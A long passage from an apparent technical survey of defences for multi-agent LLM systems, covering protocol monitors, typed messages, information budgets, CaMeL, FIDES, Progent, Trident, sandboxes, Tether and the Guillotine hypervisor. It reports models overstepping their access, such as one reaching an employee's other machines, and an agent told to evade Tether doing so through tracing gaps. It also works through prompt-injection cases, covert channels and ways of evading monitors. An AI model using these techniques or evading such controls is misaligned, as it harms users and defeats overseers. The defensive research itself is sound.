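| Planner sends *query* to Reader | send *query* | receive *query* | – |
| Reader sends *answer* to Planner | receive *answer* | send *answer* | – |
| Planner sends *propose* to operator | send *propose* | – | – |
| Operator decides *yes* or *no* | wait for decision | – | wait for decision |
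| If *yes*, operator releases the command and Worker runs it | receive *result* | – | receive command, run it, send *result* |

The fourth row shows why the extra control messages are necessary. After a *no*, the Worker has nothing to do, but its program must still receive a message saying so, or it would wait indefinitely for a command. Bollig and colleagues prove the general point with a smaller example. One participant, A, repeatedly tosses a coin and stops at the first tails, and another, B, must perform one step each time the loop repeats. B has no access to the coin tosses, so it can't determine how many steps to take unless A sends it a signal each time.

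Control messages carry a reserved tag that ordinary messages cannot contain, so no model can forge the operator's decision by writing it in an answer. The local programs must also run outside the models' terminals, because a model that could edit its own local program could ignore the protocol. All of these programs are part of the trusted computing base.

Bollig and colleagues prove two main results and have checked both with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The local programs together do exactly what the global workflow describes, apart from the added control messages. They also cannot deadlock, meaning that every unfinished run can still continue to a proper end. The designer doesn't have to search through global states, because the proof covers every workflow in the language whose messages have matching types.

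The results assume that every loop ends and the workflow finishes. They do not guarantee that a particular scheduler will give each participant its turn. A model call that never returns would still block every participant that needs its output, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work.

The proof also doesn't cover whether messages are true or safe. It treats each model call as a black box that returns a value of the right type, so a false date from the Reader or a destructive command from the Planner is acceptable as long as it arrives in the right place. In a small test, GPT-4.1 wrote ten workflows for an arithmetic problem. ZipperGen accepted all ten at the first attempt and ran them without trouble, but four produced the wrong number.

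The proof also doesn't show that the order in the workflow is sensible. In one of the paper's own examples, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and then immediately to the agent that carries it out. The reviewer's comments affect the final summary but don't delay the work, so the agent may finish carrying out the plan before the reviewer has read it. This was a deliberate choice, and the workflow is free of deadlocks. To make the review binding, a designer has to put the execution after the approval in the global workflow, and projection then preserves that order.

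### Decisions based on old information

When participants work at the same time, one of them can follow the protocol and still make a decision based on outdated information. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with guards that refer to what other participants have done. In the main example, one agent tests a change to a program, another looks for security flaws, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge the change. The guard requires the latest test result the Committer knows of to be a pass and to concern the same version of the change. The security check must meet similar conditions.

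Suppose the Committer receives a message that the tests passed. A later test then fails, but the message about the failure is still in transit when the Committer decides. The guard holds, so the Committer merges the change. Bollig proves that the monitor evaluates such guards correctly relative to the information that has reached the decider. A central monitor that recorded every message as soon as it was sent would have included the failure and blocked the merge.

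To tell which information is newer, each participant counts the events it knows about for every other participant and attaches these counts to its messages. The counts grow for as long as the system runs, so this monitor is no longer strictly a finite state machine.

For an irreversible action, a designer can require a fresh confirmation instead of accepting the latest known result. The Committer would ask the tester whether the pass still stands, and wait for the reply. This leaves less time for the result to change before the merge, but it could still change unless the tester also holds back new results until the merge is complete. The example machine avoids this problem among its models because only a *stop* can occur between the operator's *yes* and the Worker's *result*.

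### Agents with no channel to each other

A designer can also remove messages between agents altogether, as in Agentic Redux, a design presented in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026). An ontology here is a structured description of a field of work, including its objects, processes and roles. For each process, the designer lists the information that it reads or writes. Each agent handles a group of related processes and sees only the parts of the shared state on their lists.

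An agent can't write even to its own slice. It can only send a proposed change to a component called the meta-agent, which despite its name is ordinary code with a fixed list of rules. The meta-agent works out the whole state that would result and checks it against every rule. If all the rules hold, it makes the change. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or passes it to a human, depending on which rule failed. In each case, it adds exactly one entry to a permanent log.

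Sterling uses a budget to show why the agents need such a component. Agents A and B share $100,000. A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each sees only its own spending, so neither can check the total. Either purchase alone is within the budget, so both agents can reasonably go ahead, and together they spend $105,000. Database researchers call this error write skew.

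Coordination without messages therefore requires a component that sees the whole state and handles proposals one at a time. If A's proposal arrives first, the meta-agent approves it, records that $55,000 remains, and then rejects B's. If B's arrives first, A's is rejected instead. The total stays within the limit even if an attacker controls one of the agents, and the agents don't need to know about each other. The error would return if the meta-agent checked both proposals against the original $100,000 before recording either.

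The designer could instead divide the money in advance, much as Sikaroudi's library divides an agent's budget when it hands over work. Then nobody would need to see the total. But with $50,000 each, B could never make its purchase, even when A wanted nothing. The central check lets the agents use the whole budget, but every proposal must wait its turn. The wait can be long when a human has to decide, because Sterling's proof assumes that all other activity stops until the human does. The human can also approve a change that breaks the rules, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

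Even with the channels removed, two agents can still communicate if their slices overlap. When the meta-agent approves one agent's change to a shared field, the other agent sees the new value the next time it runs. A numeric field can pass on very little, but a free-text notes field can pass on a whole set of instructions, or a cheat like those in Vaid's shared file. The designer can find all such routes by comparing each pair of slices and listing their shared fields, although this will not reveal covert channels such as the timing of approvals.

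## How much can one model tell another through a restricted message?

The example machine controls when the Reader may answer the Planner, but not what the answer contains. A hidden line in the contract could make the Reader return the renewal date followed by "first email this folder to the address below". The machine would allow that message because it uses a permitted link in the permitted state, and the Planner would read it as part of its prompt. The monitor therefore has to restrict the content of messages as well as their route and order.

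### Typed messages

The designer of a typed message fixes its fields and allowed values before any model writes it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a model that reads untrusted text and a model that acts. The reading model can send whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer has vetted. It can combine these, including in short lists, but cannot send free text.

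They built three agents with and without this restriction:

| Agent | What the acting model receives | Tasks completed, without and with types | Successful attacks, without and with types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Median scores for a product's reviews | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | A list of proposed time slots | 90%, 91% | 63%, 0% |
| Bug fixing | Bug category, file numbers, line numbers | 68.3%, 45% | 98.9%, 0% |

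In the shopping test, the reading model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and from 0 to 10 on how relevant it is. An injected review can change its own scores, but it barely moves the median if there are enough honest reviews. The bug-fixing agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, solved about a third fewer bugs, because people explain bugs in prose and much of that explanation does not fit into categories and line numbers.

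It matters whether a field allows finitely many values or has no limit. Free text has no limit, and neither does an unrestricted whole number, which can encode text because computers already store text as numbers. Jacob and colleagues accept any whole number on the grounds that a number cannot act as an instruction. That is reasonable if the acting model has no reason to decode the number, but a designer can count what could get through only if the field has an upper and a lower limit.

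### Making other output impossible

Instructing the Reader to keep to a type is not enough, because an injected line can override that instruction. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing anything outside that type. It applies the method that Manus uses on tool names to the whole message, often with a finite state machine. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes text generation as transitions between states, triggered by tokens. The software works out in advance which tokens are legal in each state, so at each step it only has to look up the current state and block all other tokens. The token the model chooses then determines the next state.

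Suppose a field must contain "Panera", "Starbucks" or "Dunkin". After the opening quotation mark, the machine permits only tokens that begin one of these names. If the model chooses "Pan", the machine then permits only "era" and a closing quotation mark, so the model's only real choice is which name to write.

These machines can be large, because each state needs an entry for every token. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that, with a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, a full table takes 77 MB for a message format with 104 states and 1.5 GB for one with 1,970. Its software saves this memory by recomputing the row it needs at each step. A finite state machine alone can't handle some formats, such as trees that can be nested to any depth, so the software adds a stack of at most 64 entries to track its position. A designer who wants to count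 the possible messages should avoid such formats or set a low limit on their depth.

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a finished message, but according to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), it does not guarantee that the model finishes or that the content is correct. It can also block output that a developer wants. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a model cannot write a tool call while a format that excludes tool calls is active. This is a problem for an ordinary agent but useful for the Reader, which should never call a tool. As with tool calls, the monitor should still check the finished message itself.

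### Counting messages in bits

A field with n possible values has a capacity of log₂ n bits, the most it can carry. A yes-or-no field has a capacity of 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Together they allow 2 × 3 = 6 outcomes, for a capacity of about 2.58 bits. Because capacities add when the numbers of outcomes are multiplied, a designer can keep a running total over a whole task.

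An answer with eight options carries 3 bits, so ten such answers carry 30 bits and allow 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of answers. Nobody could review all of those combinations, even though each question looks harmless on its own.

Free text can carry far more information still. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures the freedom in a finished output by adding up log₂ of the number of legal tokens at each step. Forced text, where only one token is legal at each step, scores zero. Free text with 248,000 tokens to choose from scores almost 18 bits per token, so a 100-token paragraph scores about 1,800 bits. This somewhat overstates the capacity, because different token sequences can spell the same text.

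Capacity is an upper limit on influence, but it doesn't measure harm. Ten eight-way answers carry 30 bits and can form about a billion combinations, but the designer wrote every possible answer. A single bit can do serious damage if one of its values leads to a payment.

### Sealed handles

The Planner can often use a value without knowing it. A sealed handle is a reference that lets a model pass data on without reading it, like the variable names in Willison's design. In the contract example, a renewal date within the next ten years has about 3,650 possible values, so showing it to the Planner would send nearly 12 bits. With a handle, the Planner can propose "add the date in h1 to the calendar file" without receiving any of those bits.

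The monitor has to replace the handle with the real value before the operator sees the command, or the operator would approve the command without seeing the value in it. The monitor should also check that the value is a date. Otherwise the contract could supply a string that ends the calendar command and begins another, and the Worker would run both.

Handles alone are enough when the correct actions don't depend on what the data contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks data independent. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is an example. "If one of them asks for a meeting, create the event" is data dependent, because the correct next action depends on what the emails say. The designs below differ mainly in how they handle data-dependent tasks.

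### Plans written before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. The planning model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. As in Willison's design, a second model reads the untrusted text. Its results are stored in variables, and the planning model never sees them. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these records against a policy at every tool call.

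An attacker cannot add a step to the program, but if the program contains branches, untrusted data can determine which one runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

They also found that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injected instruction, and returned the text as a variable that no planning model had yet seen. The coordinator's program then inserted the summary into a sentence addressed to a notification agent, such as "send this summary to Julie". That agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added an email to an outside address.

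The remedy splits each request between agents into instructions, which must not depend on any tool output, and variables, which the receiving planner can use but not read. In a benchmark with 949 attacked runs for each of five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with the two-part requests. All the attacks that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately took the route just described.

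On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL's restrictions lowered the agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-part messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

### Reading selectively, or reading everything

Costa and colleagues built FIDES for cases in which the planner has to learn something during the task. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. If reading a tool result would make the planner's own label untrusted or confidential, FIDES gives the planner a handle to the result instead. When the planner needs a fact from the result, it can have an isolated model answer a question in a fixed type. The answer's label records that type, so a policy can let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer but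 not on free text. FIDES doesn't track the total information released by these answers, so a policy that accepts one yes-or-no answer would also accept a hundred.

The planner can also open a handle and read its full contents, but the policy then blocks most consequential actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, 21 succeeded against FIDES without its policy, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy. With policies on for both, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent, and 16% more when both ran on the reasoning model o1.

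*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read everything and instead restricts its tool calls. A model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and rewrites them as new information arrives. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but someone or something has to approve any that add permissions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of changes added permissions, and the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% even with every change approved. It fell to zero when a human reviewed the changes.

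Progent limits the actions an agent can take, but not how an attacker's text influences the agent's choice among them. Both the agent and the model that proposes new rules read that text in full. The text can therefore steer the agent toward any action currently allowed, and can lead to a plausible request to allow more.

### Trident's three models

*Trident*, published in November 2026, combines typed answers, sealed handles and a policy automaton under one reference monitor, and counts the bits that pass between models. Its Planner chooses actions and never reads raw untrusted text. Its Data model reads that text but has no tools or memory, and answers one question at a time in a fixed format. These two models correspond to the Planner and Reader in the example system. A third model, the Policy model, writes rules for the task from the user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool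 definitions. It never receives the Planner's requests or any tool results, because an attacker might have influenced them.

Each transition in Trident's policy automata names a tool, and its guard can check the call's arguments, whether each argument is trusted, and the values in the registers. For example, one transition allows the agent to read an email and saves the sender in a register, and the next allows a reply only to that sender.

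Three policies apply at once:

- The root policy comes from the administrator and covers every task. Neither the agent nor the user can change it.
- The task ceiling narrows the root policy to what the current request could need.
- The task policy states what the agent may do now. It can grow during the task by activating templates, which are rules with a blank that the monitor fills in later from a trusted source.

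Before the agent reads any data, the monitor checks that the initial task policy and every permitted way of filling in a template fit inside the ceiling, and that the ceiling fits inside the root policy.

The Planner can ask the Data model several kinds of question. The monitor charges each answer to an influence budget, written β, according to the number of possible answers:

| Question | Answer | Charge in bits |
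|---|---|---|
| Check | Yes or no | 1 |
| Classify | One of k categories | log₂ k |
| Select | One of n candidates, or none | log₂(n + 1) |
| Count | A number from 0 to N | log₂(N + 1) |
| Extract or compose | A sealed handle | 0 |

A refusal also conveys information. If an attacker can affect whether a call succeeds, the Planner receives one bit from the result. The monitor counts this bit against a separate feedback budget, σ. It sets the amount of each deduction before reading the answer, because an amount that depended on the answer would also convey information.

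### The caterer's invoice

In the main example in *Trident*, an office worker asks an agent to handle a caterer's email about a team event, forwarded by the worker's manager, Jane. The agent should carry out the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane. An attacker has added two lines to the email, one giving a new bank account for the payment and the other requesting the attendee list, including people's dietary and access needs.

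The root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file: Panera, Starbucks and Dunkin Donuts. The Policy model uses the worker's request to write a ceiling that allows one payment, replies to Jane and mail to one vendor contact. It also selects a template for one payment to account θ, where θ must come from a vendor record. The agent does not yet have permission to pay anyone.

The Planner opens the email and receives a handle, which counts as 0 bits. It then sends the Data model a form with four questions. The answer to whether the email contains an invoice counts as 1 bit, and the answer to which of the three vendors sent it counts as 1.58 bits. The amount and a draft reply come back as handles. The status of the form counts as 1 bit of feedback.

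The answer is Panera, so the Planner looks up Panera in the vendor records. The monitor copies the account number from that record into θ, which activates the payment rule. The Planner proposes a payment with the trusted account and the sealed amount. The rule accepts an untrusted amount below its limit, so the payment goes through, and the rule expires after one use. The Planner then replies to the caterer and notifies Jane.

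Suppose the Planner instead tries to pay the account in the email. That account is an untrusted value, so the root policy blocks the payment without asking the worker. Sending the attendee list to the outside address fails too, because that address is neither Jane's nor the vendor contact's. A small second payment to Panera, perhaps for a damaged tray, would satisfy the root policy but exceed the ceiling, so the monitor would show that exact payment to the worker, who could allow it once.

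The email can still make the Data model name Starbucks instead of Panera, or inflate the amount to as much as $5,000, and the policy allows both.

### Two theorems

The first theorem in *Trident*, authority confinement, concerns what the agent may do. At every step t,

Enabled(Pₜ) ⊆ Eₜ ⊆ A(P_root).

Enabled(Pₜ) is the set of calls the task policy allows at that moment, Eₜ is the set of calls authorised so far, and A(P_root) is the set the root automaton allows. Eₜ grows only when the user confirms a new rule. Every call that runs must satisfy the full root policy. It must also satisfy the ceiling and the task policy, unless the user approved that exact call. A rule the user confirmed during the task may exceed the ceiling, but not the root policy.

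The second theorem, bounded influence, limits how many ways an attacker can steer the agent. An observable trace is the sequence of the Planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that run. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions are fixed, all possible attacks together can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different traces, rounded down.

In the proof, all possible runs form a tree that branches at each reply counted against the bit budget. Suppose r bits remain and the next reply uses c of them. The reply has at most 2^c possible values, and each leaves r − c bits, which allow at most 2^(r−c) traces. The total is therefore at most 2^c × 2^(r−c) = 2^r. In the caterer example, budgets of 3 and 2 bits give a limit of 32 traces, but the form and the payment allow only 10. A failed form gives one trace. The answer "no invoice" gives three, one per vendor.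 The answer "invoice" gives six, because the payment to each of the three vendors can succeed or fail.

With both budgets at zero, every attack produces the same trace. This is a form of noninterference, the property that changing one party's input changes nothing another party can observe. The Planner can still move sealed data around, but it cannot respond to its contents.

A trace leaves out the contents of handles. Two runs that send different email bodies have the same trace if the Planner takes the same steps, so the bound does not limit what an attacker writes into a sealed message.

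The theorems depend on five assumptions:

- Every tool call passes through the monitor, and each model sees only its specified input, without clues such as timing.
- Each tool's description correctly lists everything the tool may read or change.
- The data store keeps track of what each value depends on, and treats unknown sources as untrusted.
- The root policy stays fixed, the solver that compares policies is sound, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
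- Calls run one at a time, and every permitted call finishes successfully.

None of them requires a model to behave well. The proofs were checked in Lean using a formal model of the monitor, and selected parts of the monitor's Python code were verified separately.

### How tight is the bound in practice?

*Trident* reports tests of its system on AgentDojo and on a new benchmark, ReplanInject, with budgets set too high to run out. The median run on ReplanInject used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Together these total 24 to 36 bits, which allow about 17 million to 69 billion traces. Such a bound is correct but gives little reassurance by itself, and *Trident* attributes its test results to the sealed text, the policies and user review rather than to the budgets.

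Some of these bits are of little use. In one published run, an agent used 10.8 bits of influence to compare two offers for equipment and pay the supplier. The two answers about delivery dates took 1 bit each, and the choice of a past transaction took 2.8. The other 6 bits came from the number of records in the bank's reply to the payment, when the Planner had nothing left to decide. A narrower reply format would have cut the total by more than half.

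In a replay of the recorded runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed with GPT-4.1 fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and successful attacks fell from 4.1% to 3.1% when the user granted every request. With the other models, task completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. Even these caps allow 2⁶⁴ traces. These results are only estimates, because a Planner that had been told its budget was running low might have asked fewer questions.

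### Trident against the other designs

ReplanInject has 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel, and in 43 of them the untrusted content determines part of the plan. Each task has two attacker goals and four styles of injection, which gives 360 attacked runs. The authors ran the full set three times. They used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, and avoided the newest models because those resist the benchmark's attacks without added defenses.

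The table shows attacked runs for the two models that every system used, GPT-4.1 first and Sonnet 4.5 second. A dash means the system never asks the user.

| System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks, every request granted | Successful attacks, user reviews | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2%, 58.9% | 68.1%, 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL | 9.8%, 8.8% | 0%, 0% | – | – |
| FIDES | 5.1%, 3.3% | 0.1%, 0% | – | – |
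| FIDES with approvals | 36.6%, 75.2% | 6.5%, 6.0% | 0%, 0% | 1.19, 1.46 |
| Progent | 35.4%, 55.7% | 33.1%, 7.0% | 11.9%, 5.8% | 2.09, 1.17 |
| Trident | 54.2%, 64.4% | 4.1%, 3.4% | 0%, 0% | 0.91, 1.18 |

No real person reviewed the requests. The evaluation counted an attack as stopped if a user would have had a chance to reject a request that showed the attacker's call. A real user would sometimes approve such a request by mistake. If that happened one time in ten, at most 0.6% of attacks on Trident would have succeeded.

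CaMeL blocked every attack but completed few tasks, because its planning model writes the program before the email has been read. The program can include branches for a yes and a no, but not for a list of unread requests. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs, including those without an attack. Another cause of failure was its data-flow policy, which in 574 runs refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377 runs, the second model failed to extract the necessary values. FIDES without approvals has a related problem, since its planner must read the content to choose the next step and then loses permission to act.

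With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident. It did so by letting its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, and once the planner had read it, the user's review was the only protection. FIDES also requested approval more often. When the user would approve at most one request per run, Trident completed slightly more tasks, 57.3% against 54.7%.

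Trident's failures came mostly from mistakes by its models. In 27 of the 48 failed runs examined, the Planner had chosen the wrong record, value or tool. Only one run failed because it needed sealed text, although a Planner that could read the emails might have chosen better in some of the others. The hardest tasks were the 18 in which the choice of actions depends on the content. Trident completed 22% to 41% of attacked runs on those tasks.

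The comparison probably favours Trident somewhat. Trident's developers designed the benchmark around tasks that other systems handle badly and wrote root policies for that benchmark, while CaMeL and Progent ran with policies written for AgentDojo. The tailored root policies mattered little, however, since Trident still completed 52.5% of attacked runs with GPT-4.1 when it used generic ones.

On AgentDojo, where only 20 of 97 tasks are data dependent, Trident has less of an advantage. It completed 64% to 84% of attacked runs across the four models, about the same as Progent with three models and more than Progent with gpt-oss-120b. With a reviewing user, one of 909 attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-120b and none succeeded against the other models. The successful attack asked the agent to visit a web page, which the root policy allowed without approval. Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5 resisted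 all 909 attacks and completed 86.8% of the tasks, compared with 82.4% under Trident.

Trident's protection is expensive. A ReplanInject run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. Runs with Trident took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5. Calls to the three models took nearly all of that time, and the monitor and tools took less than 6%.

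In another version, a coordinator gives subtasks to several specialised agents. All of them share one monitor and one pair of budgets, because with separate budgets a document could use up each agent's allowance in turn, and the bound would grow with every agent added. Without Trident, the specialists' reports carried injected text to the coordinator in 17 of 90 attacked runs. With Trident there was one apparent case, but the text was the user's own booking dates in slightly different words.

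## What keeps a model inside its terminal?

A finite state machine controls only the requests that reach it. The example machine blocks an email command from the Reader, but if the Reader's process can open a network connection, it can send the email without going through the machine. The environment around each model has to close every path except the one to the monitor.

Most of this work concerns the terminal rather than the model. A large model usually runs on a provider's servers, while a shell or script in the terminal carries out the model's commands and can use any files, connections and passwords it has access to.

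### What each barrier blocks

On Linux, isolation usually starts with a namespace, which gives a process its own view of the machine's files, running programs and network connections. The process can't open files or stop programs outside that view. A container combines several namespaces, and the administrator can make some of its folders read-only. The model can still use anything the administrator leaves inside, such as a settings file with an old password. All containers on a machine also share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape.

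System-call filtering makes such flaws harder to reach. A program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A filter lists the calls a process may make and blocks the rest. It can block all network connections, but it is too coarse to block secret files while allowing harmless ones, because a program opens both with the same call.

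A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel, so a process that breaks its kernel is still inside its virtual machine. It could then attack the hypervisor or use a folder shared with the outside. Virtual machines on the same processor can also leak information through side channels, for example when one infers what another is doing from its own memory speed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the weaknesses the company found by attacking its own systems.

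Network rules determine which destinations a terminal can reach. The safe default is to block all destinations, with exceptions for particular addresses. An exception can still allow too much: if the Worker is allowed to upload to a public code-sharing site, it may also be able to upload to an attacker's account there, since that account has the same address as the intended one.

Credentials limit what a model can do at a destination it reaches. The Worker in the example should have its own calendar key that doesn't open the operator's mail. In July 2026, OpenAI described a test in which a model connected, for no good reason, to other machines belonging to the employee it worked for. It also tried to connect to other employees' machines but failed. Separate credentials produce this kind of boundary, which confines a misbehaving model to what its owner can reach. They don't prevent misuse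 inside that boundary, so the calendar key would still let the Worker delete every appointment.

The last barrier is a fresh context, meaning a session with no memory of earlier ones. If the Reader starts a new session for each contract, an instruction hidden in one can't affect how it reads the next. This protection fails if the Reader can save notes, because they could carry text from one contract into later sessions.

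### Isolation that changes with the state

A sandbox with fixed permissions has to allow everything the model will need at any point in the task. The monitor already records the current step, so it can open and close parts of the sandbox at each transition. In the example system, the Worker's permissions could change as follows:

| State | Active model | Worker's files | Worker's network | Worker's credentials |
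|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | none | no sandbox | closed | none |
| Plan | Planner | read-only | closed | locked |
| Read | Reader, in a new session | read-only | closed | locked |
| Approve | none | read-only | closed | locked |
| Run | Worker | writable | open to approved hosts | usable |
| Halt | none | read-only, for inspection | removed | revoked |

Even an attacker who controls the Worker's terminal throughout the task can change files only while the machine is in Run, and the machine enters Run only after the operator's *yes*. Halt removes the network, and no event in the table can restore it, whereas the next approval can reopen a network that is only closed. Revoking a credential means cancelling it at the service that issued it, so that any copy the Worker made earlier also stops working.

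The table of permissions is accurate only if the monitor makes its changes in the right order. When entering Run, the monitor should check the command and update the state before it opens anything. When leaving Run, it should close the network and make the files read-only before it accepts *result* and moves to Plan. It should also stop all of the Worker's programs at the end of Run, because a program that a command left running in the background could keep a connection open while the Planner works on the next step.

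The monitor must also confirm that each change took effect. If its instruction to close the network fails, the state is Plan but the Worker still has the permissions of Run. The safe response is to go to Halt.

A designer might also create a new sandbox for every command, which can take very little time. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) presents the Layered Governance Architecture, which combines a sandbox, a language model that judges each tool call, permission tokens for messages between agents, and a permanent log. Starting the sandbox took a median of 0.95 milliseconds, and 99% of starts took less than 2.6 milliseconds. The judging model took almost a second per call.

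These figures measure speed and don't show that the sandbox holds. In an end-to-end test of 100 tool calls, the system blocked 48 of 50 malicious calls and 8 of 50 harmless ones, but the judging model made every block. The prototype used only namespaces. For real use, Ge recommends containers, system-call filters, read-only folders and a list of permitted paths, and those would take longer to start.

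A sandbox also has to be switched on. Ge examined the March 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, and found that its container isolation was optional and off by default. OpenClaw also kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where an agent controlled by an attacker could overwrite them. In the example system, the log should therefore be outside all three sandboxes, and only the monitor should be able to write to it.

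### Why the name of a command is not enough

In Run, a guard compares the Worker's command with the text that the operator approved, such as "python update_calendar.py". Despite its name, that script could also open a network connection and upload a file. A rule against well-known upload programs would miss this because the command doesn't name one. The monitor could run the script to see what it does, but by then the file might already have been uploaded.

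Tether, which Sistla and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses this by running the command without letting its effects become permanent:

1. The command runs on top of a temporary file layer. It can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. Tether records the system calls made by the command and by any program it starts.
3. A proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether checks everything the command has done so far against the rules, and then forwards the request or drops it.
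4. When the command ends, Tether applies the changes to the real files if the rules permit them. Otherwise it deletes the layer.

In the calendar example, the system calls would show that the script opened a confidential file and then tried to connect to an outside host. Tether translates such sequences into 11 abstract actions, such as "upload this file to this host", and applies its rules to those actions, so the same rule covers a script, a chain of shell commands and an ordinary upload program.

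System calls show which files a program has read, but not what it did with the contents. So if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the first one's sensitivity label, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. This avoids missing a leak, but it causes false alarms. For example, a text search across the whole disk counts as reading every secret file on it.

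Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two sets of programming and system administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful goal. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a monitor in the coding tool Claude Code that uses a language model, in this case Claude Sonnet 5, to review commands before they run.

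| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Neither version of Auto Mode caught attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line doesn't reveal them. Auto Mode also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

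Many of Tether's false alarms are defensible. In 50 of the 74 harmless runs it blocked, the agent had edited a protected file that its task didn't mention, and in 7 it had contacted a host the task didn't declare. The other 17, about 1% of the harmless runs, came from commands that opened secret files without needing their contents. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, a 4.7% rate would mean about 47 blocked harmless runs for every attack stopped.

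The perfect score applies only to attacks that Tether can trace. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background programs or database queries, whose effects Tether doesn't yet model. A stricter policy can block both, but it would also block legitimate uses. They also left out attacks that depend on meaning, such as adding harmful code to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. They estimate that 28% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22% of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content, which no monitor of this type can make. Because they refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks, Tether may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

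Recorded runs also can't adapt to the monitor. In a separate test, Sistla and colleagues told an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around Tether, either by sending out a secret file or by changing a protected one. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version and in none against the third. One of the gaps they closed involved hard links, which give a single file two names. The gaps were errors in the tracing code, so even a perfect set of rules would not have prevented them.

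### Guillotine

Tether trusts the kernel and the hardware beneath it. In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a hypervisor designed for models that might attack those too. They did not build it or measure its performance, so it is evidence only of what might be possible.

Guillotine isolates the model's own computation as well as its tools. The model's code and the control software run on different processor cores with separate memory. No wire connects the model's cores to the control software's memory, which removes many side channels. The model's cores can't directly operate a network card, a disk or even a graphics processor. The model has to write a request into a small shared area of memory, and the control software examines the request before carrying it out. The wiring therefore enforces complete mediation, but the control software must still judge each request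 correctly.

The system has six isolation levels:

- **Standard:** the model can use its permitted inputs and outputs.
- **Probation:** the control software restricts or logs more of them.
- **Severed:** the model has no inputs or outputs, but its cores keep power so that people can inspect its memory.
- **Offline:** the cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables.
- **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
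- **Immolation:** the system destroys the hardware, for example by fire or flooding.

These levels form a finite state machine in which tightening isolation is easier than relaxing it. The control software can tighten isolation by itself but can't relax it. People can do both, through a console with seven administrators. Any three can tighten isolation, while relaxing it takes five. An attacker who has won over four administrators therefore can't relax isolation, and the remaining three can still tighten it. The drawback is that three corrupt or mistaken administrators can shut the model down and keep it down, because restoring it takes five votes and the others have only four.

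The console and the control software also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so an attacker who cuts the connection shuts the system down instead of disabling the controls.

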